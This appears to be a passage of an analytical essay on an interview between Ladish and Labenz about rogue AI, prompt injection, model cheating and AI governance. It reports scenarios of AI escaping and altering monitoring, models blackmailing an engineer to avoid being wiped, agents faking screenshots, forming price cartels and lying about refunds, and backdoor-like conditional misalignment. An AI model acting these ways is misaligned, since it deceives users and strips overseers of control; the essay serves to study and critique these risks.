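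Ladish compares an AI that relies on humans to a virus, which can't copy itself and so takes over the machinery of a cell. Viruses are nonetheless the most numerous replicators known. People work in data centres because somebody pays them, and Ladish sees no reason why an AI that ran a company, or had a legal right to own property, couldn't pay them. AI systems might come to own nearly everything without crime or violence. They could also persuade people or blackmail them. He doubts that people would keep data centre jobs forever, since a superintelligence could design better maintenance workers.

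The comparison with viruses works well for survival but less well for control, because living off a host is much easier than directing one. Malware has spread through other people's computers for decades, as O'Reilly says, without gaining any control over what their owners do. Ladish's argument about wages and property is stronger because it doesn't depend on this comparison. Its weak point is that people would have to keep granting AI systems more rights and more money after they had begun to lose control.

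In Ladish's scenario, a rogue AI hacks mainly to escape monitoring. AI companies read what their models write before acting, which makes it hard for a model to plan against them. Ladish thinks a few thousand copies running elsewhere might be enough to work out a plan. He would then expect them to come back and hack an AI company, because most of the compute is there. They might alter the monitoring so that the staff saw nothing wrong. If he is right, an outbreak could be dangerous with fewer than the 13,000 copies that Palisade's online simulator produces in twelve hours. The Decoder notes that the simulator assumes an endless supply of targets and that Palisade calls the result an upper limit.

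### A fast future and a gradual one

Ladish thinks that how far a rogue AI gets depends on how quickly models improve. In the fast scenario, AI systems take over the research that improves AI, and soon they can use compute in ways that people thought were years off. Agents then act outside human control, and he thinks it is "probably game over pretty fast".

In the gradual version, models are superhuman at some parts of hacking but "derpy" at managing long projects. Humans remain better at strategy and coordination, and use their own agents for defence. Criminals and governments also attack with agents, and worms spread through poorly secured machines but seldom get far into well-defended ones. Ladish is still uneasy about this future, because the United States and China might each fear that the other's better models were already inside its systems, and even a security professional often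 can't tell whether a computer has been hacked.

The incidents of summer 2026 look more like the gradual version, since the agents were skilled at breaking in but poor at judging where they were. But that version depends on a human advantage that may not last long. Air and colleagues cite METR's finding that the length of tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. People also increasingly rely on AI for defence, so they would have to trust that their own agents were not working against them. Ladish expects that within about five years this trust could be the only thing keeping people safe.

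### Personas that spread through people

Ladish also sees a kind of replication that doesn't require hacking or copying a model's weights. He and Labenz discuss *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an online essay about people who had formed intense attachments to chatbot characters, mostly on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some became convinced that they should help the character spread its values, and posted prompts online that could lead another chatbot, even one built on a different model, to take on the same character. Labenz compares the prompts to seeds or spores.

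Ladish considers this natural selection, which doesn't require any model to plan it. Characters that encourage their users to spread them will become more common than those that don't, especially if they're good at it. He notes that the models involved weren't very clever and that OpenAI had trained them partly on what people found compelling.

These characters persist by getting people to copy them, so they already do on a small scale what his route through humans requires. But each one runs on a model that a company can retrain or withdraw, so Jon Stewart's question about pulling the plug is easier to answer for them than for a worm. A prompt saved on somebody's website would survive that, and could work on the next model. Ladish's account of selection is plausible, but neither he nor Labenz gives figures on how many of these characters spread or for how long.

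### The lethal trifecta on two computers

Ladish advises people to let their operating system and browser update automatically and to use a different password for every site. For anyone running agents, he points to Simon Willison's idea of the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. The danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email. An agent with all three can follow those instructions and send the private data to the attacker, but the theft fails if any one is missing.

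Labenz runs AI agents on two computers. His laptop is logged in to all his accounts and holds about five years of his messages in a database that Claude can search, so he gives agents only small, specific jobs there. A Mac mini runs an agent that works on longer projects by itself. That agent has its own Gmail account and notes on the people and organisations Labenz deals with, limited to what he would tell a human assistant.

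Ladish thinks this is fairly sensible, and it does help with another danger he mentions, that an overeager agent will delete files or send emails by mistake. It protects less against data theft. The laptop holds the private data, and any message from a stranger in those five years of correspondence is untrusted content. If the agent can also send messages from the accounts, the laptop has all three parts of the trifecta. The Mac mini has less to steal, but its Gmail account lets strangers write to the agent and the agent write back. Labenz admits he is probably fairly vulnerable and says he needs all three abilities to some extent.

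He suggests two remedies. One is to let the agent read only from a list of trusted sources, which would help as long as nobody had hacked those sources or slipped instructions into something they passed on. The other is to route everything between the two computers through a single channel. That could make things worse if the channel worked automatically, because an attacker who fooled the agent on the Mac mini could have it request private data from the laptop. Labenz, or a very strict filter, would need to approve what crossed the channel. A simpler fix on the laptop would be to let the agent draft messages but not send them.

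Ladish says he hasn't spent much time on agent security and has no good answer. He advises Labenz to have his agents research it. Labenz already plans to give Claude the transcript of the conversation and tell it to work out what he should do, then do it.

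## Why Ladish doubts current alignment, and the agreement he wants

Labenz's plan to let Claude secure his computers depends on work he can't easily check. Ladish thinks current models are least reliable on that kind of work, and his pessimism about alignment starts with that weakness.

He does think it's good news that models don't seem to be scheming over the long term and haven't developed a survival drive. He calls them "neither aligned nor misaligned", because a model that can work alone for only 12 or 24 hours can't steer the world towards a good or bad outcome for humanity. He compares current alignment work to training a dog. A well-trained dog leaves the food on the table alone when its owner is out of the room, but that doesn't show whether it cares about its owner. Ladish thinks dogs do care, but that models can't yet care or fail to care in a lasting way. He expects them to gain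 that capacity, because AI companies want agents that could run a business, which requires long-term goals.

Models cheat, above all on tasks whose results people can't easily check. Training rewards whatever looks like success, so a convincing fake can get as much reward as honest work. Companies have a commercial reason to fix this for long programming jobs. But the things people would most need a powerful AI to get right, such as how humanity fares over the next 20 or 50 years, are the hardest to check. Ladish therefore expects models to be most misaligned on those, and good behaviour on tasks that people can check does little to reassure him.

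He describes two ways this could go wrong. A model might come to value being good at maths and programming for its own sake, because those skills earned rewards, and then push humans aside to do more of both. Or it might learn to look good, much as Ladish did growing up in a religious environment with many rules, where he became skilled at seeming obedient while doing what he liked when nobody was looking.

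The weakest step in this argument is the one from cheating to long-term goals. A model that fakes a result to finish a job is showing the task-completion drive, which ends with the job. Such cheating doesn't show that a later model with lasting goals will have bad ones. But if developers can't check a model's goals, they won't know whether those goals are bad, and that uncertainty is enough to support Ladish's case for caution.

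### METR's evidence on cheating

Ladish's main evidence is METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, for which METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's summary of the findings in its *Progress Report* (2026) supports both his bad news and his good news. Agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to finish the work or appear to have finished it, but METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

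*Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from Secure AI Now's advocacy newsletter, gives some of the report's details. METR documented 44 incidents, and 16% of successful runs on its hardest tasks involved cheating. One agent faked a screenshot of a web app as proof that it had finished the job. Another accidentally saw the correct answer to a question and widened its confidence interval so that its own answer wouldn't look suspiciously precise.

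The 16% figure doesn't by itself show that models cheat more often on harder tasks. Honest attempts at very hard tasks often fail, so cheats would make up a larger share of the successes even if the rate of cheating stayed the same. Hard tasks also aren't always hard to check. A program that would take a person weeks to write can be easy to test, and METR found agents strong at such work. To support his argument, Ladish needs evidence that, among tasks of similar difficulty, models cheat more when their work is harder to check. The fake screenshot is closer to what he means, since it only works if nobody opens the app.

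METR also concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a serious effort to shut it down. For its conclusions about alignment, METR gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misalignment, which seem to include Palisade's shutdown experiments. It relied more on incidents that companies had reported and on cheating it saw in its own tests.

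### The benevolent basin

Labenz, more optimistic, suggests there may be a "benevolent basin", a range of possible AI characters that training can steer a model into and where it will tend to stay. With enough training on written principles and on virtue, models might genuinely want to be good. Labenz says he would have called this insane five years earlier. He has since seen Claude, left to talk to itself, drift into a kind of bliss, which he ranks in the best 1% of the outcomes he had expected.

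Ladish says he has "very little" hope for this. Claude's ethical advice impresses him and makes him slightly more optimistic. But he says he would find Labenz baffling if Labenz gave such good advice and lied as much as Claude does. Such people are unusual, but he thinks this combination is close to the default for models, including Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. He doesn't think training a model to say moral things gives it moral motives.

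Anthropic's research on blackmail partly tests that claim. In a fictional scenario, a model learns from a company's email that an engineer is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes threatened to expose the affair. Ladish had pressed researchers at a conference to find out why, and he celebrates the answer that Anthropic published about two weeks before the interview came out.

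*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the behaviour largely to gaps in safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools. When the model was given control of an email account during a crisis, it seems to have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AI characters in fiction often do. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Google DeepMind had attributed such behaviour mainly to prompts that stressed the goal. Both explanations could be right, since such a prompt would cause worse behaviour in a model whose training had never covered the situation.

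The finding came mostly from controlled experiments in which Kutasov and colleagues changed the training data and measured how the model then behaved. Ladish credits it to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, but he counts such experiments as progress too.

Their attempts to fix the misbehaviour are more relevant to the basin. They first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down similar temptations, which lowered its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faced the ethical dilemma and the model only gave advice, worked equally well. Training a model to say moral things changed what it did, which counts against the sharp separation Ladish describes.

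The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on this blackmail evaluation. The score is weaker evidence of good behavior in other situations for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic had trained them on scenarios much like the test. Despite its zero, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5. In a later study of simulated deployments, Anthropic found new failures, including agents that altered records or hid a change to code.

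This should somewhat weaken Ladish's doubts about the basin. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the improvements survived reinforcement learning, which seems to answer his fear that intense training will erode good behaviour. But they tested this with exercises aimed at making the model harmless, while Ladish is worried about training on difficult tasks where cheating pays off. They say they don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in exercises that encourage it, and that aligning superintelligent AI remains unsolved. His argument about hard-to-verify tasks therefore mostly holds.

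### Orchids and vending machines

Ladish thinks AI models naturally tend toward deception, and he draws on an example from plants. Some orchids have flowers shaped like a bee or a wasp. The insect tries to mate with the flower and carries its pollen to the next orchid that fools it. The plant has no mind, but natural selection kept the shape because it worked. Ladish concludes that AI systems don't need to learn deception from humans, and that humans are unusual in having built cultures that value honesty.

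The comparison is partly sound, but an AI company can change what it rewards if it notices the deception, while nobody was there to penalise the orchid. Much therefore depends on how often the company would notice.

Labenz expects commerce to make alignment harder, because customers will want agents that conceal things. A negotiating agent that reveals the highest price it will pay is of little use to its owner. He mentions Vending-Bench, a test from the company Andon Labs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, setting prices, ordering stock and negotiating with suppliers, some of them adversarial. The prompt tells the model to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance.

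Several Claude models did well at this but behaved badly. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview formed price cartels and lied about paying refunds. Opus 4.8, which Andon Labs tested around the time of the interview, only fixed prices, and did so less often. The next model, Claude Fable 5, didn't keep this improvement. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, it invented a cheaper competing offer to pressure a supplier, and in another of the company's business simulations it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Claude Opus 5 then set a record with an average final balance of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model made up supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in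 simulated vending competition* (2026) describes similar behavior by another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

Opus 4.8 also earned less than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Its honesty may plausibly have reduced its profit, but the results don't isolate that effect, and Andon Labs reports other differences that could explain the drop. At its highest setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so it had to condense its memory of earlier events more than twice as often. It also did poorly on another benchmark.

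Ladish rejects the objection that a model told to do whatever it takes in a simulation is just playing the game. He says that people will naturally tell models to maximise revenue, and that a model which is aligned "unless you say these bad words" isn't robustly aligned. His reply is convincing when the model cheats customers out of refunds, but less so when it bluffs about a rival's quote, because plenty of human negotiators would do the same.

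### Inoculation prompting

Another explanation Labenz had seen for Claude's ruthlessness is that the benchmark's prompt resembled ones Anthropic uses in training. When reinforcement learning accidentally rewards a model for cheating, the model may start to act like a cheat in general. To prevent this, developers can use inoculation prompting, which adds a line to the training prompt saying that such tricks are allowed there. Because the model has permission, it shouldn't learn to cheat more generally, and it should stop cheating once the line is removed. A business prompt that says to do whatever it takes might accidentally give that permission again.

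Ladish thinks the method is worth trying but calls it a patch. He doesn't expect such patches to survive intense training unless people deeply understand how training shapes motives. He vaguely recalls work by "Owen", probably Owain Evans, showing that the method wasn't robust. Evans worked on a study of the problem.

In that study, *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on bad examples, such as insecure code, along with inoculation prompts. The models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, sometimes even when it said the opposite. Training on a model's own answers or adding reasoning to the examples generally reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Dubiński and colleagues still consider inoculation prompting potentially useful, provided developers know that passing a test doesn't rule out bad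 behaviour elsewhere.

A simpler experiment in the same paper shows how narrow the trigger can be. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes containing poison. The model then gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when someone said they were bored on a fishing trip, but never when they said they were bored on a road trip.

Newer variants have not solved this. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) replaced the ordinary wording with an invented term to try to confine the bad behaviour to that term, but every related cue the researchers tried brought some of it back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that revive the behaviour most strongly also produce internal states close to the one the inoculation prompt produces. This could help developers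 predict which prompts are dangerous, and is a small part of the understanding Ladish wants.

So far, "patch" seems a fair description. These experiments also support his view that good test results can mislead. They don't fit his story about the outwardly obedient teenager, though, because a model that turns nasty when fishing is mentioned isn't hiding anything.

### Counting chips

Near the end of the interview, Labenz offers several technical ideas, including Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a "Scientist AI" and a system for tracing every agent's actions to a known person or company. Ladish wants such ideas explored further, but he places most of his hope in giving researchers more time.

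Ladish first wants governments to know where the advanced chips are and what people are using them for. Once the United States and China each knew where the other's chips were and roughly what they were running, they could agree not to hand AI development over to AI systems. He calls handing it over "pretty insane" at present because nobody understands the systems' motives well enough. The agreement would rule out full recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a more capable one, but companies could still make products and develop medicines. He doesn't want the ban to be permanent, and says people might be ready in five or ten years.

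Ladish concedes there is a coordination problem, because Anthropic fears that if it holds back, a competitor will go ahead. He wants governments to solve this by making everyone's activities more visible and setting limits for all. He thinks the monitoring is technically feasible, even between countries that don't trust each other, and says the biggest difficulty is politics and messaging.

At least one company in the race, Anthropic, agrees in part. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic said the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily halt work on the most advanced AI, and argued for a pause that others could verify. Anthropic gives up little by supporting an option that doesn't exist, and in the meantime it has been automating more of its research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own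 code* describes an internal test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

Humans still supervise that work, so Anthropic hasn't handed over AI development in Ladish's sense. But the share is climbing month by month, and an agreement would have to set a limit where there is no obvious one. Anthropic based its estimate on ratings from its own models, whereas a foreign inspector would have to make the estimate from outside, perhaps against the company's wishes. Counting chips wouldn't be enough, because one data centre can serve customers and run automated research on the same machines. Inspectors would also struggle to verify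 whether AI systems are directing the research, and Ladish doesn't explain in the interview how monitoring would show this.

Others object to the aim itself. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke against international control at a summit in India in February 2026. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists among his themes "the rejection of global governance for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty". Ladish could answer that a deal between two governments needs no global regulator, but it would still require the United States to let a rival see what its most valuable computers are doing, which is hard to reconcile with sovereignty as Kratsios uses the word. Thorstad didn't aim his criticism of the shutdown argument at this proposal, but anyone who agrees with him that there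 is little reason to expect AI systems to resist people in a catastrophe will see less reason to delay the benefits of AI.

American policy since the interview has gone mostly in Kratsios's direction. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also backed a rapid expansion of data centres. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Outside audits could make American companies more transparent, which Ladish wants,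 but they would not reassure a company worried about a Chinese competitor.

The British government has moved closer to his position. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Burnham plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China, so the two governments whose agreement Ladish considers essential would at least take part in the talks.
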